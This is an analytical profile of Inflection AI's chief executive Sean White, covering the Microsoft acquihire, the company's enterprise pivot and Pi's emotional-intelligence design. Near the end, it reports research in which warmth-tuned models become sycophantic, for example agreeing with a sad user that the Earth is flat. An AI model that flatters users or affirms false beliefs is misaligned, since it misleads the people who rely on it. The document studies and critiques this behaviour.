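# Sean White of Inflection AI on trustworthy and emotionally intelligent AI

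## Sean White's career and the company White took over

Sean White is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Inflection AI, the company that developed Pi, a chatbot whose name stands for "personal intelligence". White became chief executive on 19 March 2024, the same day Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's three co-founders. Almost all the other employees went with them. *Sean White*, a speaker page for the HumanX conference, shows that White was still in charge two years later and lists a 2026 talk on building AI with emotional intelligence.

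White's views attract attention because Inflection was one of the very few companies building frontier models, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. In a March 2025 interview, Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, White still placed Inflection among seven leaders in the field, but he called the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) "a distraction for us". That is an odd position for the head of a frontier developer, and how much of it White chose rather than inherited depends on what happened in March 2024.

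### From augmented reality to start-ups

White studied computer science at Stanford and completed a doctorate in the subject at Columbia in 2009. The doctoral research was on augmented reality, which overlays computer-generated information on a person's view of the physical world through a headset or hand-held screen. White (2009), in *Interaction and Presentation Techniques for Situated Visualization*, complains that visualizations of data mostly sit on an office desktop, far from the things they describe. White's alternative, "situated visualization", shows the data at the place or object it is about.

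In one prototype, a botanist photographs a leaf, and the software compares its shape with those of known species and shows the likely matches beside the leaf. In another, urban planners in the Manhattanville area of New York look at a street through a hand-held device and see carbon monoxide readings as red spheres, placed where the team took the measurements. Genetic data floating in an empty room would also be augmented reality, but White would not count it as situated, because nothing in the room relates to the data.

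VentureBeat credited White with inventing the phrase "situated visualization" in a May 2024 profile of Inflection's new management. But White wrote in his dissertation that other researchers had already built visualizations that took account of context, and only lacked a general term for them. Other researchers have since adopted the term. Lee, Sedlmair and Schmalstieg (2023), in *Design Patterns for Situated Visualization in Augmented Reality*, call situated visualization an increasingly popular area of research.

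White developed the plant work with botanists at the Smithsonian Institution, and joined them on a collecting trip to Plummers Island, Maryland, to see how they identified species before designing anything. In field experiments, identification was faster with the resulting tool. The work also made White a 2009 laureate of the Tech Awards, which honour technology that benefits people. The software offered candidates for the botanist to compare. This seems similar to the aim White describes for AI today, to "augment people and augment organizations", but White draws the connection only loosely. In the Tech Brew interview, White mentions the doctorate and a long-standing interest in using technology "to make the human experience better" as reasons for joining Inflection.

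White's business career began well before the doctorate. The fullest account is Semi Permanent's *Dr. Sean White*, a speaker biography for a design festival. It lists a research post at Interval Research, the laboratory of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, then chief technology officer at the internet company WhoWhere?, and a vice-presidency at the web portal Lycos after it bought WhoWhere?. White also founded a company called RecNet and was chief technology officer of NeoCarta Ventures. Later, at Nokia, White set up the Interaction Ecologies Group, which worked on wearable devices, connected household objects and augmented reality.

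After Nokia, White founded and ran BrightSky Labs. The company used machine learning to help people share their videos, according to AWE's *Sean White*, a speaker page from an augmented-reality conference. White developed BrightSky while in residence at Greylock Partners, a venture capital firm where Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and later of Inflection, is a partner. So White had ties to Hoffman's firm long before taking over Inflection.

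### Open speech recognition at Mozilla

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced White's arrival on 11 April 2016. Mozilla's *Welcome Sean White, Vice President of Technology Strategy* (2016) describes his job as advising on projects across the organization, beginning with virtual and augmented reality and connected devices. By April 2018 he was launching a browser for virtual-reality headsets, and Fortune's *Mozilla's Latest Version of Firefox Is Made for VR* (2018) gave his title as senior vice president for emerging technologies. His last title at Mozilla was chief R&D officer. His published biographies do not say when he left.

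White built the Emerging Technologies group, which Semi Permanent credits with projects including the Rust programming language, the AV1 video format and Hubs, a product for meeting in virtual spaces. Rust had its first stable release in May 2015, eleven months before White joined, so the group can only be credited with later work on the language.

Speech recognition is the part of White's Mozilla years most directly relevant to AI, and he wrote about it under his own name. A speech recognizer learns from recordings paired with accurate transcripts. Large companies can collect these from their own customers. Everybody else has to find or buy them, and The Register (2017) put the price of even limited commercial collections at "upwards of tens of thousands of dollars". According to VentureBeat's *Mozilla winds down DeepSpeech development, announces grant program*, the available free and paid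 data was not enough to train Mozilla's own engine, DeepSpeech. The search for more led to Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, which anyone may download.

White announced the first releases of Common Voice and DeepSpeech in a Mozilla post of 29 November 2017. Common Voice then held nearly 400,000 recordings, about 500 hours of speech, from some 20,000 people. DeepSpeech got 6.5% of words wrong on a standard test, which White described as approaching human performance on the same recordings. White argued that a handful of large companies dominated commercial speech recognition, leaving start-ups and researchers with little choice. He also wrote that existing services often failed to understand people with different accents, and that many understood men better than women, because of biases in the training data. The hope was that the Common Voice recordings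 would help with this. The 6.5% figure does not show that DeepSpeech handled accents or women's voices any better, since it comes from a single test set of clean recordings and White gave no breakdown by accent or sex.

White worried that control over speech recognition "could end up in just a few hands", as IAPP's *Mozilla launches new project aimed at democratizing data* reports. Mozilla responded by giving away its DeepSpeech model and the data, though it later wound DeepSpeech down. At Inflection, by contrast, White counts a private dataset that was expensive to build among the company's chief advantages.

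White now talks a lot about trust, but no source found credits him with a part in Mozilla's campaign for "trustworthy AI" or in the 2020 paper that set out the thinking behind it. The campaign belongs to the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit parent of the company that develops Firefox. Mozilla Foundation's *Growing our movement and growing Mozilla to shape the AI era* lists trustworthy AI among the Foundation's own programmes of advocacy and grants. White's published biographies focus on browsers, speech and programming languages and do not mention the campaign or the paper. The 2017 post shares some of the campaign's concerns, especially bias in training data, but this does not show that White contributed to the campaign.

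### Inflection before March 2024

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 and described it as an "AI-first consumer products company". Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, was chief executive, and Simonyan was chief scientist. According to Fortune, Suleyman originally planned an AI "chief of staff" that would manage a user's personal and professional life. In May 2023, Inflection instead released Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted for its supportive manner as much as for its knowledge.

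Investors put $1.525 billion into Inflection, by VentureBeat's count, including $1.3 billion in 2023 from a group that included Microsoft, at a valuation of $4 billion. Inflection spent much of the money on computing and on training its own models. The last of these before the deal was Inflection-2.5, which the company said reached more than 94% of the average performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

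Inflection is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside the owners' financial interests. This legal status does not specify how much weight the purpose gets, which matters because White cites the status when arguing that people can trust the company.

Pi did not have enough users. Inflection reported millions a week, and VentureBeat reported about six million a month in May 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had access to internal documents, saw a weaker business. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA found that Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbot sites and that Inflection, unlike many competitors, had failed to substantially increase or sustain its user numbers.

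### The Microsoft deal

The CMA lists the parts of the March 2024 arrangement but blacks out the sums. The figures below come from *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a deeplearning.ai article that summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

| Part of the deal | What it did | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Moved Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff to a new division, Microsoft AI | Not public |
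| Non-exclusive licence | Let Microsoft use Inflection's intellectual property, which Inflection still owns and may license to others | About $620 million |
| Waiver | Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring | About $30 million |
| Credit line | Enlarged an existing loan facility from Microsoft and loosened its conditions | Not public |
| Transition services | Had former Inflection engineers, now at Microsoft, support the company they had left | Not public |

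Inflection used the proceeds and its remaining cash to pay investors $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had invested, and let them keep their shares. VentureBeat reported that about 70 people left with Suleyman, while *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* says Microsoft took most of a staff of 70. By mid-May, with a new management team in place, Inflection had about 12 people.

Inflection AI had already chosen its new direction when White arrived. *The new Inflection* (2024), the post that named White chief executive, also announced that the company would concentrate on custom models for commercial customers. White has since argued for that course and decided how to carry it out. The company's frontier laboratory had moved to Microsoft by the time he took over, so he did not have a fully staffed one to turn around.

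White firmly denies that Microsoft acquired Inflection. "All Microsoft did is they licensed our code and our intellectual property," he told Tech Brew, adding that Inflection remained independent and that Microsoft got no access to users' information. Microsoft made a similar case to the CMA, arguing that employees had resigned individually to accept separate offers, that the deal did not depend on a minimum number of them accepting, and that Inflection kept Pi and all its intellectual property. On this view, Microsoft had gained "bare assets", much as any employer does when it recruits from a rival.

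The CMA disagreed. British merger law covers deals involving an "enterprise", which means all or part of a business's activities and need not be a legal entity. A group of employees can qualify if their know-how allows an activity to continue under a new owner. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying licences separately on the open market. It concluded that Microsoft had, because the team came with established projects and ways of working and could continue developing consumer AI immediately. It also reasoned that intellectual property in such a fast-moving field soon loses its value without the people who know how to develop it. The need for a transition agreement supported the same conclusion, since Inflection's new staff required help from their predecessors.

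So the deal fell under merger control. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Microsoft/Inflection Sets the Roadmap for CMA Analysis of "Acquihire" Transactions* (2024) calls this ruling the first published decision by any competition authority on an "acquihire", a deal in which one company hires another's staff instead of buying the company.

The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because rival chatbot makers did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious competitive threat, and the CMA thought they could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if consumers came to value them. The CMA also noted that Inflection's plans for business customers were at an early stage, and that none of the potential customers who had looked at its models named a feature that made them more attractive than better-established suppliers' models.

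White's statement and the CMA's finding can both be true, because Microsoft bought no shares in the deal and Inflection still exists and owns what it owned before. But as a description of what changed hands, "all Microsoft did" leaves out most of the table above. White's own account of how the technology works also counts against it. In the same interview, he compared the skill of training very large models to "alchemical texts", knowledge that practitioners pass down and seldom publish. White maintains that Inflection still has that skill, although most of the practitioners had gone to Microsoft.

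## The turn to business customers and away from the frontier race

### The "AI studio" and the cap on Pi

In a 20 May post, *Redefining the Future of AI*, White (2024) called building a leadership team one of the first tasks of the job and named three executives. Vibhu Mittal, who had worked on the first prototypes of Google Translate, became chief technology officer. Ted Shelton came from the consultancy Bain as chief operating officer, and Ian McCarthy, formerly of Microsoft and LinkedIn, took charge of products.

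Inflection planned for its dozen or so employees to run an "AI studio" that would help companies build assistants with personalities to suit their brands. According to VentureBeat, the studio would sell customer-support agents and bots that answer employees' questions, and would license the technology to chatbot suppliers. Shelton imagined a hotel chain's assistant that recognizes a caller and remembers the last booking in Palm Springs. Developers could also apply to test an API that let their software send requests to Inflection's model. Mittal thought competitors would need at least a year to match Pi's emotional intelligence, and Hoffman said the company had money for 18 months, so the studio had to find paying customers fairly quickly.

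Pi was free, and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, were Inflection's largest expense. In August 2024 the company capped free use. Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* reports that White said the cap would affect people who send "many, many messages a minute" for hours at a time. Until shortly before, Inflection had considered phasing out the consumer version. Inflection also began letting users download their conversation history, which they could keep, use with another company's model or bring to Inflection's coming business product. It worked on this with the Data Transfer Initiative, and both hoped it would lead to an industry standard.

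Cutting back saved less than the company expected. Mittal (2025) writes in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* that Inflection also closed the versions of Pi on WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. The number of users fell, but many of the most loyal ones moved to Pi's own apps and discovered the voice feature there. People talk more than they type, so costs stayed high. Mittal concluded that savings would have to come from more efficient models.

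Mittal's reasons for keeping Pi were commercial. Pi showed business customers that Inflection could run a service for millions of people, and its users tested new models. White told Tech Brew that keeping Pi also helped the company carry out its duties as a public benefit corporation. Both may be true, but Inflection came close to closing Pi, so the public purpose cannot have been decisive.

### Inflection 3.0 and "you own your own intelligence"

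On 7 October 2024, *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise* (White, 2024) announced a system for large companies that ran on a new model, Inflection 3.0, and opened the API to paying developers. Intel published its own announcement the same day. Neither announcement gave the model's size or any test scores.

Pi had run on Nvidia's GPUs, but the new system would run on Gaudi 3, Intel's competing AI chip. Mittal says buyers were bidding against each other for Nvidia's chips, and job applicants asked how many GPUs Inflection had before accepting an offer. Business customers would face the same shortage, so Inflection's engineers spent several weeks rewriting hundreds of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. At launch, customers could use the system through Intel's cloud service. A server with everything installed, for customers to run on their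 own premises, was due in the first quarter of 2025.

White wrote that "we're seeing up to 2x improved price performance" on Intel's hardware. According to the notes under Intel's announcement, the figure comes from Intel's comparison of two Gaudi 3 chips with two Nvidia H100s. Intel used its own measurements for the Gaudi 3 chips and Nvidia's published data for the H100s, and estimated prices partly from internal analysis. The doubling is therefore a chipmaker's best case for its own chip, and the notes do not mention Inflection 3.0.

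Gaudi also sold poorly. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the Intel executive Michelle Johnston Holthaus admitting that the company was not yet in the market for AI chips in cloud data centres "in a meaningful way". Intel later called IBM Cloud's adoption of Gaudi 3 the chip's first major commercial deployment, which implies that Inflection had made no major sales on Gaudi 3 by then. Inflection did not depend entirely on the chip, since Mittal wrote in March 2025 that its software ran on both Intel and Nvidia hardware.

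White's slogan for the product, on a podcast made with HumanX, was "You own your own intelligence". Inflection fine-tunes a copy of its model, training it further on the customer's policies, product information, past documents and preferred tone. This changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, so the customer gets a version that nobody else has. The customer then installs that version on its own machines (on-premises) or in a private cloud. Shelton pitched this as "we'll bring the model to you" in SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI and Intel partnership accelerates model deployment for critical enterprise workloads* (2024). An employee's question, the documents the model consults and the answer can then all stay inside the customer's network, whereas with an ordinary API, the question and any attached documents would go to the model provider.

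The promise is weakest at the start of this process. According to Intel's announcement, Inflection does the fine-tuning, so the customer's documents stay in the network only if Inflection does that work there too. Neither company says in its announcement where the fine-tuning happens.

White's best example is a wealth-management company that he described to Tech Brew in March 2025 but would not name. The company cannot let its data leave its network, so it cannot use an ordinary API. It also uses the system for help with what its people say and do, so White argued that the model has to be good at conversation. He said a model that produces "a book report" is much less useful to them than one that can hold a Socratic dialogue. White did not describe a particular task, but an adviser might use the model to prepare for a call with a client who wants to sell everything after the market falls.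 The model could review the client's holdings and the firm's rules and help the adviser plan the call, without Inflection seeing any of it.

"Own" is a strong word for what the customer gets. In his announcement, White lists the data, the fine-tuned model and "the architecture it runs on" as things the customer owns, and Intel adds that a customer's fine-tuned model is not shared outside the organization. But HFS Research's *LLM leader shakes GenAI market with enterprise software licensing* describes the business as selling software licences with support and service agreements. A customer with exclusive use of its own version would still need Inflection for the next base model, and HFS Research warns of lock-in. HFS Research liked the idea for companies with a lot of AI experience, but for others it saw high upfront costs, a need for scarce technical staff, and difficulty estimating how much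 spare computing capacity to buy.

By August 2025, Inflection AI had shortened the argument on its home page to "You own it, so your data is safe". Ownership alone does not make data safe, because a company that runs its own model also has to secure it, and a model that has learned from confidential documents may reveal them to an employee who should not see them.

Inflection also argued that owning a model is cheaper than using one in the cloud. Its press release *New Report Reveals Benefits of AI Sovereignty for Enterprises* presents a study conducted with the analyst firm GAI Insights. The study estimates that a large call centre would save $200,000 in the first year, and nearly $1.2 million in the third, by running a model itself instead of using GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 in the cloud. Inflection had an obvious interest in this result. The press release also estimates that a 1% productivity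 gain is worth $30 million a year to a 45,000-person call centre. If the two estimates describe centres of similar size, a cloud model that raised productivity by just 0.04 percentage points more would cancel out the third-year saving. On Inflection's own numbers, then, the quality of a model matters far more than where it runs, which is awkward for a company that was giving up the race to build the best one.

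### UiPath and the three purchases

Inflection next wanted its assistant to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On 22 October 2024 it announced a partnership with UiPath, which sells robotic process automation, software that follows fixed steps in other programs, such as copying figures from an invoice into an accounting system. UiPath (2024) presented the partnership as a private alternative for its many customers in regulated industries, who worried about the risks of public AI models.

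McCarthy (2024), in *Bringing Agentic Workflows into Inflection for Enterprise*, explains how the work is divided between a large language model (LLM) and UiPath's software. An LLM is probabilistic. It builds its answer from likely continuations of the text so far, which sometimes produces a hallucination, a fluent but false statement. McCarthy considered even a small risk of this unacceptable when a company's reputation is at stake. UiPath's software is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same steps. In the combined system, an employee makes a request in ordinary language, the model interprets it, and UiPath runs an automation that the company has set up in advance. White told HumanX that automating medical paperwork, for example, would leave doctors more time for patients.

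This makes the system more reliable because the model cannot invent a new way to pay an invoice. But it can still misunderstand the request and start the wrong automation, or supply the wrong invoice number. Inflection AI nevertheless claimed in a November press release that the feature "solves the challenges of AI hallucination".

White also overstated the benefits of private deployment. In October, Inflection AI bought Boundaryless, a Swiss company that installs UiPath's software for large businesses, and it became Inflection's first European office. In the announcement, White said the system runs on-premises or in a private cloud, "so it can be fully trusted to act on your employees' behalf". Running a model on the customer's machines protects the customer's data but doesn't make the model's actions correct.

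White was more careful with Tech Brew a few months later. He complained that "agentic" could mean at least three things: a system that watches a person's screen and copies what they do, a batch of tasks that runs on a schedule, or programs that represent different people and negotiate with each other. He said screen-reading was "really cool" but "works 40% of the time", and he called UiPath a "stepping stone" until screen-reading improved. It has since improved a lot. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, lists a score of 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well a model operates a computer. White gave no source for the 40%, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Failing about one time in ten would still be far too often for payroll, so the argument for deterministic software holds for routine work where mistakes are expensive, but it is weaker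 for the many office tasks that nobody has automated in advance.

The other two purchases, in November 2024, were BoostKPI and Jelled.ai. BoostKPI's software lets employees ask questions about company data in plain language. Jelled.ai's software picks out important matters from email and Slack messages and drafts replies in the user's style. "What we couldn't build, we could buy," Mittal wrote. All three companies supplied things to use alongside a model, and none of them trained large models.

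### White's case against the race

White told TechCrunch in November 2024 that he had no wish to match a rival's 100,000-GPU system. In the later Tech Brew interview, he was declining to match systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs. The reason was partly money, but White also presented the decision as a choice of "design criterion". He was much more interested in asking how to augment people and organizations than in asking how to make AGI.

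Many people took this to mean that Inflection had stopped building models. White corrected them in March 2025, saying that the company was still training "state-of-the-art" models with more parameters (adjustable internal numbers) than its earlier ones. Mittal's post of the same month describes a new family of models that use a "mixture of experts", a design that reduces computation by using only part of the network on each piece of text. Mittal mentions only one test, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. The test dates from 2019 and is a weak basis for calling a model state-of-the-art in 2025.

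Critics were saying that AI had hit a "data wall" because developers had already used all the text on the internet. Hays (2024), in *Inflection's CEO talks about rebuilding a startup*, reports that White thought this was probably right for free data, but said the data inside companies was "nowhere close" to running out. That is a good reason to work with companies. However, Inflection also promises customers that their fine-tuned models will never leave the organization, so Intel's manufacturing records could improve Intel's version without improving Inflection's base model.

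White also told TechCrunch that existing models already met most business needs. He claimed that the "thinking" in new models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was largely another name for delay.

The first claim looks wrong if "business needs" includes the work that businesses pay people to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. Almost a year after White's remark, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, against 21.3% or less for the three other models in its table. A customer who had settled for a 2024 model would have missed nearly all of this progress. White's claim is easier to defend for drafting emails or answering questions about company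 policy, which is much of what Inflection was selling. But even there, Inflection's partner Intel had a different experience. Kyle Short, who directed generative AI and automation at Intel, told SiliconANGLE in October 2024 that his team sometimes had to restart a trial because newly released capabilities had "changed the game".

Later developments have also weakened the claim about thinking. A thinking model uses the extra time to write out intermediate steps, and it can notice and correct a mistake before the user sees an answer. By June 2026, reasoning was always on in Claude Fable 5, and users could choose among five levels of effort, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic's 41.3% came from a model working at high effort. It is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% came from thinking, because the models also improved in other ways. White had a point about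 waiting, which is a real drawback in a live conversation with a customer.

White would presumably answer that capability is only part of what a company buys. The wealth manager cannot send its data to the best model if that model runs on someone else's computers. Businesses also want a model that fits their way of working and behaves consistently from day to day. These are good reasons to build what Inflection built, but they don't show that a weaker model is good enough. A frontier developer that offered the same privacy would also take away much of Inflection's advantage.

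### Customers and results

The only customer Inflection has named is Intel, which was also its hardware partner. At first the two companies announced only their "anticipation" that Intel would be an early customer. Two weeks later Intel's chief information officer, Motti Finkelstein, said Intel was "testing the use cases". He was speaking in the SiliconANGLE interview, which Inflection and UiPath had sponsored.

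In December 2024 White told Hays that Inflection had "a good, healthy pipeline" but would not say how many customers it had, saying most were not ready for an announcement. The company had grown to about 70 people by then, which White estimated was slightly more than before the Microsoft deal. In March 2025 he told Tech Brew that "hundreds of people" were paying to use the API, some of them for wellness products, and that API users were only starting to experiment. The same month Mittal reported that Inflection had delivered models and applications to its first customers, in the cloud and on-premises. In his letter on the company's home page in August 2025, White still referred to "pioneering early customers" without naming any.

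Confidentiality is normal in regulated industries, so the missing names prove little. It is a bigger problem that Inflection has published no revenue from the enterprise business and no before-and-after measurements from a customer. When Hays suggested that the company's offer was rather pragmatic, White replied with the reaction of someone who had tried a prototype, "Oh, my God, I would use this every day." He added that the product would increase the return on investment, but gave no figure. In July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) announced a new range of experiments with Pi for consumers.

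## Emotional intelligence as a design aim for Pi

Inflection shifted its focus from consumers to businesses in 2024 and partly back in 2026, but White presented emotional intelligence (EQ) as its main advantage throughout. In a May 2024 interview with VentureBeat, White and his new colleagues described EQ as the ability to perceive a user's mood and respond in a way that feels considerate and helpful. They contrasted it with IQ, meaning knowledge and reasoning, which they thought had received most of the field's attention.

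### Active listening

White complained that the leading models had "lots of knowledge" but were "not necessarily actively listening". As an example, Hoffman described asking several chatbots how to console a friend whose cat had died. Pi's rivals all gave much the same list of suggestions, such as sending flowers or helping with daily tasks. Pi acknowledged that the loss must be hard, pointed out that Hoffman knew the friend, and asked how the friend would most want him to be present. Hoffman thought Pi had the same list available but had responded to the "emotional fabric" of the question.

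Anyone who asked would get the same list. Pi's question could prompt Hoffman to mention something only he knows, perhaps that this friend hates fuss and would rather go for a walk. But this is a single exchange that Inflection's co-founder recalled from memory, and his account stops before Pi suggests anything. Someone who wanted five quick ideas might well prefer the list.

White also told VentureBeat that "we have the best EQ out there", but no widely accepted test existed to verify this. Shelton, the chief operating officer, said the lack of one showed how unusual Inflection's focus was, and promised an initiative to create an objective benchmark for the industry. It is unclear whether the benchmark ever appeared. White's 2026 post on emotional intelligence and the company's July 2026 product launch do not mention it.

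The only outside support in the interview comes from a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who compared chatbots on "empathetic conversation" and found that Pi did better than Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. VentureBeat did not name the professor or say how many conversations the comparison covered, who judged them or by what standard. The 2023 comparison used a version of Pi that Suleyman's team had built, and all three rivals have changed a great deal since.

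### Putting the personality in the weights

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. This gives the model knowledge, but web pages seldom show whether a reply comforted the person who received it. "There's no label corpus around it," Mittal, Inflection's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat. The company therefore used large collections of emotional conversations between real people, some about deeply personal problems. It then refined the model's personality through what it calls "empathetic fine-tuning". Mittal said the company had hundreds of thousands of examples for this step.

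Mittal also said this fine-tuning was almost on the scale of pre-training, which is hard to reconcile with the number of examples. If Inflection had 900,000 examples of 1,000 words each, they would total 0.9 billion words, whereas developers pre-train large models on trillions. Mittal may have meant the effort or the cost.

A cheaper way to give a chatbot a personality is to describe it in a prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before the user's first message. White considers this unreliable, saying that a personality made from prompts alone "will frequently get confused about which personality it is". As the conversation grows, the instructions become a smaller part of the text the model responds to, and the user may write something that conflicts with them. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights, which affect every word it produces.

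Other researchers have had similar doubts about prompts. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which a chatbot's friendliness had to stay at a fixed level for a month. The researchers adjusted the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, partly because participants could have overridden a prompt with their own instructions. Inflection uses a different technique based on the same reasoning, though a personality that is hard to override is an advantage only if it is a good one.

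### From a sandwich to "relational intelligence"

Pi's personal touch persuaded White to take the job, according to VentureBeat. His favourite example came from a trip to see family, when he asked Pi whether anybody in town sold muffaletta sandwiches and where to find the best one. Back in San Francisco, he opened the app to ask about something else, and Pi asked whether he had managed to try the muffaletta. "There was something crazy and magic about that," he said.

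A language model does not retain earlier conversations by itself. Software around it has to save them, choose what is relevant and add that to the text the model receives. In 2024, Pi could draw on at least 100 turns of conversation and the most important facts about the user. The app also ranked the user's apparent needs so that a passing remark would not dominate the conversation. OpenAI soon offered similar features. It had improved ChatGPT's memory a month before the interview, and VentureBeat noted that its new GPT-4o model also showed more emotion.

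White's later claims about Pi go beyond remembering facts. In *HumanX*, a post about the April 2026 conference of that name, White wrote that Pi "maps out 88+ emotional states over time" in its conversations, to improve understanding. Presumably Pi could then notice that a user who was anxious about a new job in March had become bored with it by May. White did not list the states or report how often Pi identifies them correctly. The number alone does not show much, because finer distinctions are also easier to get wrong. Sadness is fairly easy to tell from anger, but even a friend would find it hard to tell disappointment from discouragement in a two-line message. Inflection could check Pi's accuracy by asking users how they felt and comparing their answers with Pi's.

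The same post calls EQ "a design discipline, not a feature", and describes it as shaping a product's architecture from the start. By then White had also added a third quotient, AQ, for the ability to take action. *Sean White on Inflection and AI frontiers* (2024), an October episode of Hoffman's podcast Possible with White as the guest, had already covered AQ. It also included a live test in which Pi handled a difficult situation at work. The setting was friendly, since Hoffman co-founded Inflection.

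By July 2026, the sequence White described had grown to four steps, from raw IQ through emotional and agentic to relational intelligence, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval*. "Relational intelligence" is Inflection's term for AI that takes account of a user's relationships and stage of life. White argued that existing assistants are too transactional because they complete a request without taking further account of the person who made it.

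Inflection AI put the idea into a product on 21 July 2026, when it launched Inflection AI Labs, a programme of public experiments and research. The first experiment, Pi Journeys, adapts Pi to a stage of life, such as becoming a parent, caring for a relative, changing career or growing old. It uses new approaches to memory and fine-tuning, and takes the user's contacts and relationships into account. According to VentureBeat's summary, the company calls it a "memory prosthetic". For example, Pi might remind a user looking after an elderly father that a sister offered to take over at the weekend, and suggest ringing her. This requires Pi to hold information about the sister, who may never have agreed to that.

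The ordinary version of Pi also gained better voice, conversation and memory, and added reminders, to-do lists and shopping tools. Pi now runs on several fine-tuned models instead of a single proprietary one. If the personality belongs in the weights, as White argued in 2024, Inflection has to keep that personality consistent across all of them.

Labs published a report on consumers alongside the launch. It found that the average AI user tries roughly two AI tools a day and three a week. The future capabilities people said they would value most included a coach to motivate them, a chef to suggest recipes and a DJ to choose music. Inflection concluded that AI "should be a relational tool, not just a transactional one". The coach fits that conclusion, but asking for a recipe or a playlist is highly transactional. Respondents also said that tone and emotional understanding influenced which AI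 they chose, which is better evidence that people want EQ.

### Warmth and sycophancy

An assistant that tries to make people feel understood may end up telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. White knows about this problem, and writes in his HumanX post that the goal is for Pi to "know you well enough to be genuinely useful", not to mirror users' personalities back at them "sycophantically". The distinction is reasonable, but there is now good evidence that it is hard to maintain in training.

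Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote each chatbot answer to be more empathetic, informal and validating while keeping the content. Then they asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with checkable answers.

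The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the task. The warm versions did worse on all four tasks, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
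|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

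Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models to be cold, using the same conversations with blunt, neutral answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warmth therefore probably caused the damage. With one exception, the warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a model could pass such tests and still agree with a sad user about something false. White told VentureBeat that Inflection's models combined the best EQ with "GPT-4 equivalent IQ", and the evidence for the IQ claim came from standard tests.

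The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) gives two further details that bear on White's case. First, fine-tuning on only 1,617 conversations made the models noticeably warmer. Hundreds of thousands of examples may well teach something subtler, but rivals need far fewer to copy the tone. Second, prompting two of the models to be warm also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. White prefers fine-tuning because it makes a personality last, but it seems to make the side effects last too.

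Ibrahim and colleagues did not test Pi. Their training data consisted of existing answers in a friendlier style and was not designed to teach tactful disagreement. Inflection's conversations between real people may include good examples of such disagreement, such as a friend gently explaining why a plan will not work. But the original Pi sounded a lot like the study's warm models. Fortune (2023) observed that it used validating and supportive language in every turn, and Suleyman said it opened with a supportive line and tried to reflect back what it had heard. So far, White's statement about sycophancy describes an intention. Inflection could settle the matter by running the same questions on its models before and after empathetic fine-tuning.

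### Dependence and loneliness

Even an accurate and kind chatbot could do harm if people came to rely on it instead of on each other. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the largest early trials on this question, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

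On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the season. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers did not assign usage time, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk to it more. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to depend on it more, which is somewhat of a problem for Inflection because it sells its AI as both trustworthy and empathetic.

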